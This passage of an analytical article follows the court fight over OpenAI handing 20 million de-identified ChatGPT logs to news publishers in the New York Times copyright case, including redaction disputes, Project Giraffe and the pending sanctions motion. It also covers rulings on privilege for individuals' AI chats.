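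She also relied on *Concord v. Anthropic*, a music publishers' lawsuit in California in which Anthropic had to produce a sample of five million records. OpenAI objected that Anthropic had volunteered its whole sample, so that court never had to decide whether privacy concerns should prevent a forced disclosure. This is a good reason not to treat the case as a precedent on privacy.

Techdirt complained in *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) that nobody had asked or notified the people affected. The complaint about notice is fair, but the article's figure of 20 million users is wrong, because the order covers 20 million conversations and one person may have written several. In a letter opposing reconsideration, News Plaintiffs (2025) called OpenAI's concern for privacy "simply a pretext".

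### The three safeguards

At the start of December, Wang refused to reconsider. She accepted that users' privacy interests were "sincere" but found that three safeguards protected them. The sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of retained chats, OpenAI was removing identifying details, and the protective order limited who could see the chats. OpenAI had told users that only the Times's outside lawyers and their hired technical consultants would have access.

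The smaller sample does not protect people whose chats are in it, as OpenAI pointed out. De-identification gives them more protection, but OpenAI submitted two sworn declarations that its process was not designed to remove private but non-identifying information, such as source code, trading strategies or medical details. A combination of harmless details can also identify someone. In 2006 America Online released the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters identified one of them. AOL had published its data, however, whereas the protective order would bind everyone with access to the ChatGPT sample. The users' privacy therefore depends largely on whether the lawyers and consultants obey the order and keep the data secure.

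OpenAI also accused Wang of a double standard, because she had refused to make the Times hand over its employees' chats with OpenAI's models. The Times had claimed a reporters' privilege over those chats, which most ChatGPT users could not do. The contrast is still uncomfortable for the Times, because it regarded de-identification as enough protection for everyone else's chats.

Wang held that every chat in the sample was relevant. Those containing the publishers' text bore on their claims, and the rest bore on OpenAI's defence of fair use, the rule that permits some unlicensed copying. OpenAI argues that people use ChatGPT overwhelmingly for purposes unrelated to the news, so the publishers could reasonably ask to test that with the same chats. OpenAI replied that classifiers could run the test, which is a reasonable suggestion, but a classifier's labels are hard to check without reading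 at least some of the chats it labelled.

Wang also wondered why OpenAI had gone to the expense of de-identifying all 20 million chats if it never meant to produce them. Either it had changed its mind, she wrote, or it had done so as a tactic or for some unidentified reason, and "[n]either bode well for OpenAI". OpenAI answered that it always de-identifies conversations before analysing their content, and cited a study of ChatGPT use in which its researchers de-identified a million messages. That explains the de-identification, but not why OpenAI waited until October to propose handing over only the hits.

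On 4 December Wang ordered OpenAI to also give the chats to the authors suing it in a related class action, but paused that requirement while OpenAI took its objections to Stein. She refused to pause the handover to the newspapers.

### Stein's ruling of 5 January 2026

OpenAI relied mainly on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 appeals court decision about thousands of wiretapped phone calls in an insider-trading case. The court had faulted a judge for ordering disclosure of all the calls instead of only the relevant ones, and had held that a protective order did not fix the problem. The precedent appeared strong because it also concerned the private conversations of people outside the lawsuit.

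Stein rejected the comparison and affirmed Wang's orders. The calls in *Rajaratnam* were secretly recorded, and the legality of the wiretaps was in dispute. According to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*, Stein concluded that ChatGPT users had weaker privacy interests because they had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI, which retained them "in the normal course of its business". ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, given the safeguards.

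The distinction is sound but proves less than it may seem to. People voluntarily tell things to doctors and banks and still expect them not to share the information with strangers. Stein's reasoning also fits retained chats much better than the segregated ones. A user who deletes a chat has tried to take it back, and OpenAI kept such chats past its usual deadline because of a court order, not in the normal course of business. If the publishers ever ask for the segregated data, OpenAI could cite Stein's distinction to oppose the request.

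OpenAI also argued that Rule 26 required Wang to consider its less burdensome proposal. Stein replied that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to order the least burdensome discovery possible. The rule requires judges to limit discovery that a party can get from "some other source" with less burden, but OpenAI was offering a smaller selection from the same source.

Some critics thought OpenAI had drawn attention to its own practices. Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, said that a company that really cared about privacy "wouldn't be collecting all this data to begin with". That is a little unfair, since many users want access to their old chats, but OpenAI could not have produced conversations it had not kept.

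### Nineteen billion redactions

OpenAI had already made the sample available on 15 December, while its objection was pending. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI had used an AI tool to apply more than 19 billion redactions. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes a process meant to mask identifying details "and other private information". It also describes access controls to stop the Times from copying or printing chats not directly relevant to the case.

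At a hearing on 15 January 2026, Wang calculated that this came to over a thousand redactions per log. *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reported that she called the volume "frankly mindboggling" and told OpenAI to redo the work quickly with a lighter touch. OpenAI said it had "augmented" an existing redaction tool. Wang answered that OpenAI had added layers of redaction "to the point that the data is unusable", and that this was no excuse after months of fighting over the logs.

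A publishers' lawyer complained that OpenAI was "even redacting the city the user is in", according to live notes by Inner City Press (2026). This was a particular problem for the New York Times, the Orlando Sentinel and the San Jose Mercury News, because a tool that removes city names may also remove the words an expert would search for to find their articles.

OpenAI may have de-identified the chats too heavily out of caution, since it had just told Stein that ordinary de-identification left too much private information behind. The publishers regard the excess as obstruction. Wang's remarks show that the first version was useless as evidence, but not why OpenAI made it that way.

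OpenAI delivered a replacement on 22 January, a week before fact discovery closed. The publishers say it still had many redactions, including redactions of some of their own names and web domains, and that these hampered their searches. OpenAI maintains it complied with the production order, and in August 2026 it accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

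## The 2026 dispute over compliance, and AI chats as evidence in other cases

### Wang's doubts and the 88 million logs

On 27 and 28 January 2026, within a week of receiving the replacement sample, the publishers' lawyers questioned Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI engineer who had signed five sworn declarations about the company's logs. He testified under Rule 30(b)(6), which lets a company choose someone to answer on its behalf. Three days later, the publishers asked Wang to make OpenAI hand over 78 million ChatGPT conversations it had collected for an internal programme called Project Giraffe, along with the results of its tests.

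OpenAI objected to producing the chats, saying that they came from the same pool as the sample of 20 million, were unrepresentative and incomplete, and would be a massive burden to produce and raise privacy problems. At a hearing on 11 February, Wang said there was an "ongoing issue about how and whether my May 13 order was complied with", and added that the order had been explicit. She did not find that OpenAI had violated it.

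On 9 March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs, the 78 million chats plus a second set of 10 million. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), they dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block the reproduction of protected books and articles. They are therefore more useful than newer chats for finding articles the models had memorized. The publishers say neither set contains chats in which ChatGPT fetched articles from the web while answering, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Wang postponed ruling on the plaintiffs' request for sanctions.

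### Monaco's second deposition and Project Giraffe

Wang also ordered Monaco to testify again. She found that repeated objections by OpenAI's lawyers, and the resulting answers, had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the first deposition. Law360 reported in April 2026 that she also found Monaco unprepared, though she could not tell whether he had prepared too little, prepared improperly or misunderstood what the rule required.

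The second deposition took place on 8 April, and the publishers based their 9 July sanctions motion mainly on it. They say in the motion that the work behind Project Giraffe began in May 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and produced a filter against copied text. According to the publishers, OpenAI staff gathered tens of millions of conversations after ChatGPT's launch. The staff also built tools to search the training data for the publishers' articles, strip personal details from chats, and run tests that OpenAI called evaluations. The public copy of the motion does not show most of what these tests measured or any of their results.

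The publishers set this account against what OpenAI had told them and the court.

| OpenAI's statement | What the publishers say was true |
|---|---|
| March 2025, lawyers' letter: OpenAI had no existing tool that could search for the publishers' intellectual property | Soon after the Times sued, OpenAI had searched its API logs for the examples in the complaint |
| May 2025, Monaco under oath: OpenAI had no mechanism to search a large set of decompressed logs for specific content, and would have to design one | Project Giraffe already had tools for searching large sets of chats |
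| August 2025, Monaco under oath: 20 million chats was far more than he had ever de-identified with the company's software | OpenAI already had 78 million de-identified chats, which it had collected by June 2023 |

Some of these contradictions may be weaker than they look. In May 2025 Monaco was answering a demand to search all the surviving logs, most of them compressed and offline. Those logs numbered in the tens of billions, far more than the 78 million chats that engineers have already extracted. His August statement was about what he personally had done with one piece of software. But the May declaration also covers any "large dataset" of decompressed logs, which is hard to reconcile with Project Giraffe if its tools did what the publishers describe. The parts of Monaco's testimony that would settle this are redacted, so outsiders cannot tell whether he contradicted his declarations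 or the publishers exaggerated what he said.

OpenAI included the name Project Giraffe in a list of search terms it sent in June 2024, and by February 2025 the publishers were asking about particular Giraffe datasets. OpenAI replied that the tool they had identified did not do what they wanted. In June 2025 the publishers said they believed one dataset contained an analysis of copied text in real users' chats, and OpenAI's lawyer told them this belief "was mistaken". The dispute is therefore mostly about whether OpenAI described the project honestly, rather than whether it hid the project's existence. The publishers say that at least one of OpenAI's outside lawyers knew the truth, and they cite a log in which OpenAI recorded that a Giraffe document was prepared at its lawyers' direction.

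### Did OpenAI keep deleting chats?

Much of the deletion the publishers complain about happened before the Preservation Order. They say OpenAI destroyed billions of consumer chats that users had deleted or chosen not to save, along with nearly all of its API logs. OpenAI had described these practices to the Times in February 2024, so the dispute is over whether OpenAI should have changed them.

The publishers also complain that OpenAI compressed "tens of billions" of consumer chats on at least 24 occasions after the Times sued. This complaint is weaker because Rule 37(e), which covers lost electronic evidence, applies only to information that is actually gone. Compression does not destroy chats, and OpenAI later retrieved the sample of 20 million chats from compressed storage.

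The publishers' most serious allegation is that by the time OpenAI delivered the sample, it had deleted more than a million (5%) of the conversations they had picked in August 2025 and substituted others. Wang had ordered OpenAI to set aside old chats that users deleted in the summer of 2025, and the publishers had individually requested the chats at issue.

OpenAI might have a partial defence based on the dates. Its duty under the order to preserve newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, and it did not deliver the sample until December. Purging chats between those dates would not have breached the Preservation Order, although OpenAI would still have lost evidence it knew the publishers wanted. The publishers allege that the deletions took place while the order was in force, but the public copy of their motion does not say when the deletions occurred.

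The publishers also rely on Monaco's answer when they asked what OpenAI had done to comply. The answer is redacted, but in the publishers' paraphrase, OpenAI considered complying, decided it would be hard, and took no steps. This can't be true of all the data, because the publishers signed an agreement in October 2025 about chats that OpenAI had segregated under the order. Monaco may have been referring to something narrower, such as deletions from the offline archive. If so, OpenAI could have obeyed the order for recent chats but not for older ones, which is more plausible than either full compliance or none.

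OpenAI replaced another 731,402 conversations because of what it called a processing error. That is 3.7% of the 20 million in the sample, not the further 5% the publishers claim, so on these figures the total replaced is nearer 9% than their 10%. The publishers' expert concluded that the substitutions left the sample with too few RAG chats, but the size of the shortfall is redacted.

### The penalties the publishers want

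News Plaintiffs ask the court for five things:

- a ban on OpenAI's use of the 20 million sample for any purpose
- a finding that ChatGPT's logs show, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" use and copying of the publishers' work in its answers
- a ban on OpenAI's arguing otherwise
- an instruction to the jury that these findings are binding
- payment of the publishers' lawyers, experts and costs for the effort of getting the evidence

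The plaintiffs also want the jury to hear that OpenAI deleted billions of logs. They want to keep using the sample themselves to show how ChatGPT works, but not to show how often it copies.

A ban on the sample would hurt OpenAI, which uses it to argue that verbatim copying is rare. In October 2026, OpenAI told the court that its expert had found only 24 instances in the 20 million chats, and that the publishers' own experts had found similarly low rates, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one instance in every 830,000 chats. If the sample is representative, ten billion chats would still contain about 12,000 instances, which the publishers can call extensive copying.

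The substituted chats probably make little difference. If 9% of the sample is missing, the missing chats would need to contain verbatim copies at about 12 times the rate of the rest to double the overall rate. That is possible if they were mostly RAG chats, so the redacted share matters. The count of 24 also leaves out close paraphrases.

The binding findings would practically decide the question the logs were supposed to answer. Rule 37(e) requires intent for a penalty this harsh, and the publishers argue that OpenAI had it. They say that in January 2025 they asked OpenAI to search each month's logs for their articles before deleting or compressing the logs, and that OpenAI defeated the request by saying it had no way to do so. If OpenAI knew this was false, the deletions continued because of a lie. This is the publishers' best argument on intent, but it depends on the redacted testimony,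 and OpenAI can answer that it was following deletion rules it had set for ordinary business reasons.

The publishers therefore rely more on Rule 37(b), which covers disobeying a court order and does not require intent, though a judge considers how wilful the disobedience was. Even so, a finding of "substantial and systematic" copying seems disproportionate to the loss of a twentieth of a sample. Awarding costs for the repeated deposition would be much easier to justify, since Wang has already found that OpenAI obstructed the first one.

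### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press for its report on the motion, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). Ian Crosby, the Times's lead lawyer, said that OpenAI had "lied to the Times, the Daily News plaintiffs, the public and the court" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

OpenAI opposed the sanctions motion in mid-August, calling it an "end run around proving their case." The company said it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on one of the largest productions in American litigation, according to MLex. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI also accused the publishers of mischaracterizing events and treating routine discovery practices as violations.

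OpenAI gave a more specific defence in its earlier letters and arguments, which the publishers quote in order to attack them. It said that it could not search all its outputs for any training data, a much larger task than searching one prepared dataset. It told Wang that the Giraffe tests were "trying to answer a different question", though it recognized that this question was closely related to the publishers'. In May 2026 it told the publishers that they had been able to inspect the 78 million chats since April 2025, on the computer where they examined its training data.

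If that last claim is right, the publishers had access to chats they accuse OpenAI of hiding. The claim is also awkward for OpenAI, which had spent February arguing that handing over the same chats would threaten its users' privacy. The publishers suggest that OpenAI either did not know what it had produced or buried the dataset on purpose. The simpler explanation is that OpenAI's lawyers did not know, which would be careless but not a plan to conceal evidence.

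On its public page about the lawsuit, OpenAI accuses the Times of secretly deleting evidence of Times employees' use of OpenAI's models. It does not discuss the sanctions motion there, but it rejects an older charge that the publishers repeat in the motion, that OpenAI engineers erased their search results in November 2024. OpenAI says that the publishers had asked for a change to the machine's settings, that the change wiped a temporary drive they should not have been using, and that they only had to run the searches again.

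As of early December 2026, the court has not ruled on the sanctions motion. The parties are also waiting for a decision on summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, as Rijo (2026) reported in November in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. The publishers' own request for summary judgment covers only training, so the court could rule on it without deciding how often ChatGPT copies articles for users.

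### Bulk samples in other copyright cases

Like the Times, other copyright plaintiffs want users' chats as evidence of what the model does, and it hardly matters who wrote the prompts. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, the California case that Wang relied on, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen used a formula to set the size of a sample and later ordered Anthropic to produce the whole sample. OpenAI borrowed her formula when it argued for a smaller sample in New York. According to a November 2025 news report, *OpenAI slams court order*, Wang remarked that OpenAI had not explained why van Keulen's later order should not apply as well. The formula can be used to calculate how many chats a reliable estimate requires, but not to decide whether the other side's lawyers have to read them.

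The news publishers have also asked for logs from Copilot, the chatbot of OpenAI's co-defendant Microsoft. In January 2026 they asked Wang to order Microsoft to produce the logs "immediately" in a searchable form that they could use remotely, Ars Technica reported. Microsoft declined to comment, and the outcome is unclear. If bulk samples become routine, lawyers in a dispute about a chatbot could see the chats of users who did nothing to attract a lawsuit.

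### One person's own chats

The issues are different when lawyers or prosecutors want a particular person's chats. That person is usually a party to the case, knows about the demand and can oppose it. De-identification would not protect them, because the aim is to learn what they wrote. The usual dispute is over privilege, the rules that keep some communications out of evidence.

In *United States v. Heppner*, Bradley Heppner, a businessman facing fraud charges in New York, had used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to work through his possible defence and later shared the results with his lawyers. Federal agents found about 31 documents from these chats on devices they seized from his home. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product rule, which protects preparation for a lawsuit, covered the documents. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer,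 that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose chats, and that Heppner had used Claude on his own initiative. Rakoff left open whether the answer might be different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use it.

Rakoff also cited Stein's ruling on the 20 million chats for the view that people have no substantial privacy interest in what they voluntarily tell an AI service. That goes further than Stein, who had only called those interests weaker. Stein was also dealing with de-identified chats, while Rakoff's use of the ruling helped prosecutors read the chats of an identified man.

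The same month, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti in Michigan protected the AI chats of Sohyon Warner, who was suing her former employer without a lawyer. The defendants wanted everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Patti treated the material as work product. He rejected the argument that she had given up protection by typing it into ChatGPT, writing that AI programs are "tools, not persons".

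The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. Sharing a secret with almost any outsider can destroy attorney-client privilege, whereas a litigant normally loses work-product protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent or making it likely that an opponent will get it. The civil rule also expressly covers documents a party prepares for herself, and Warner was acting as her own lawyer. Rakoff, in a criminal case, read the protection as mainly covering lawyers' work. Prompts written by lawyers have a stronger claim to protection. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a California judge held in 2024 that the work-product rule protected prompts that authors' lawyers had written to test ChatGPT, because the choice of prompts reflected the lawyers' legal thinking.

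None of these decisions depended on OpenAI or Anthropic keeping deleted chats. The documents in *Heppner* were on the defendant's own devices, so a stricter deletion policy at Anthropic would not have protected him.

### Altman's "AI privilege"

Congress could create the privilege that Altman called for in June 2025. Federal courts could in principle create it too, since they may develop new privileges under Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The Supreme Court recognized a psychotherapist privilege this way in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), reasoning that people will not speak openly in therapy if a court can later obtain what they said. Many people now tell chatbots the same kinds of things, and fear of disclosure could discourage them too.

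The law professor Ira Robbins opposes a privilege for AI chats in *Against an AI Privilege* (2025), which Rakoff quoted in *Heppner*. He argues that existing privileges protect a trusting relationship with a human professional who owes duties to the client and can be disciplined for breaking them, and that a chatbot has no such duties. This is a good objection to treating every chat as privileged, since most chats have nothing to do with a doctor's or lawyer's work. It is less persuasive for someone who describes symptoms or a legal problem to a chatbot because they cannot afford a professional.

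A broad privilege would also protect OpenAI. The chats that reveal people's secrets are often the only record of what ChatGPT told them. If every chat were privileged, the Times could not have used the sample to measure copying. People harmed by a chatbot's advice could waive the privilege for their own chats, but they could not get other users' chats to show a pattern. A narrower rule could prevent identified people's confidences from being used against them and still allow de-identified samples in lawsuits about the product. That rule would have helped Heppner, but not the users whose chats are in the sample of 20 million.
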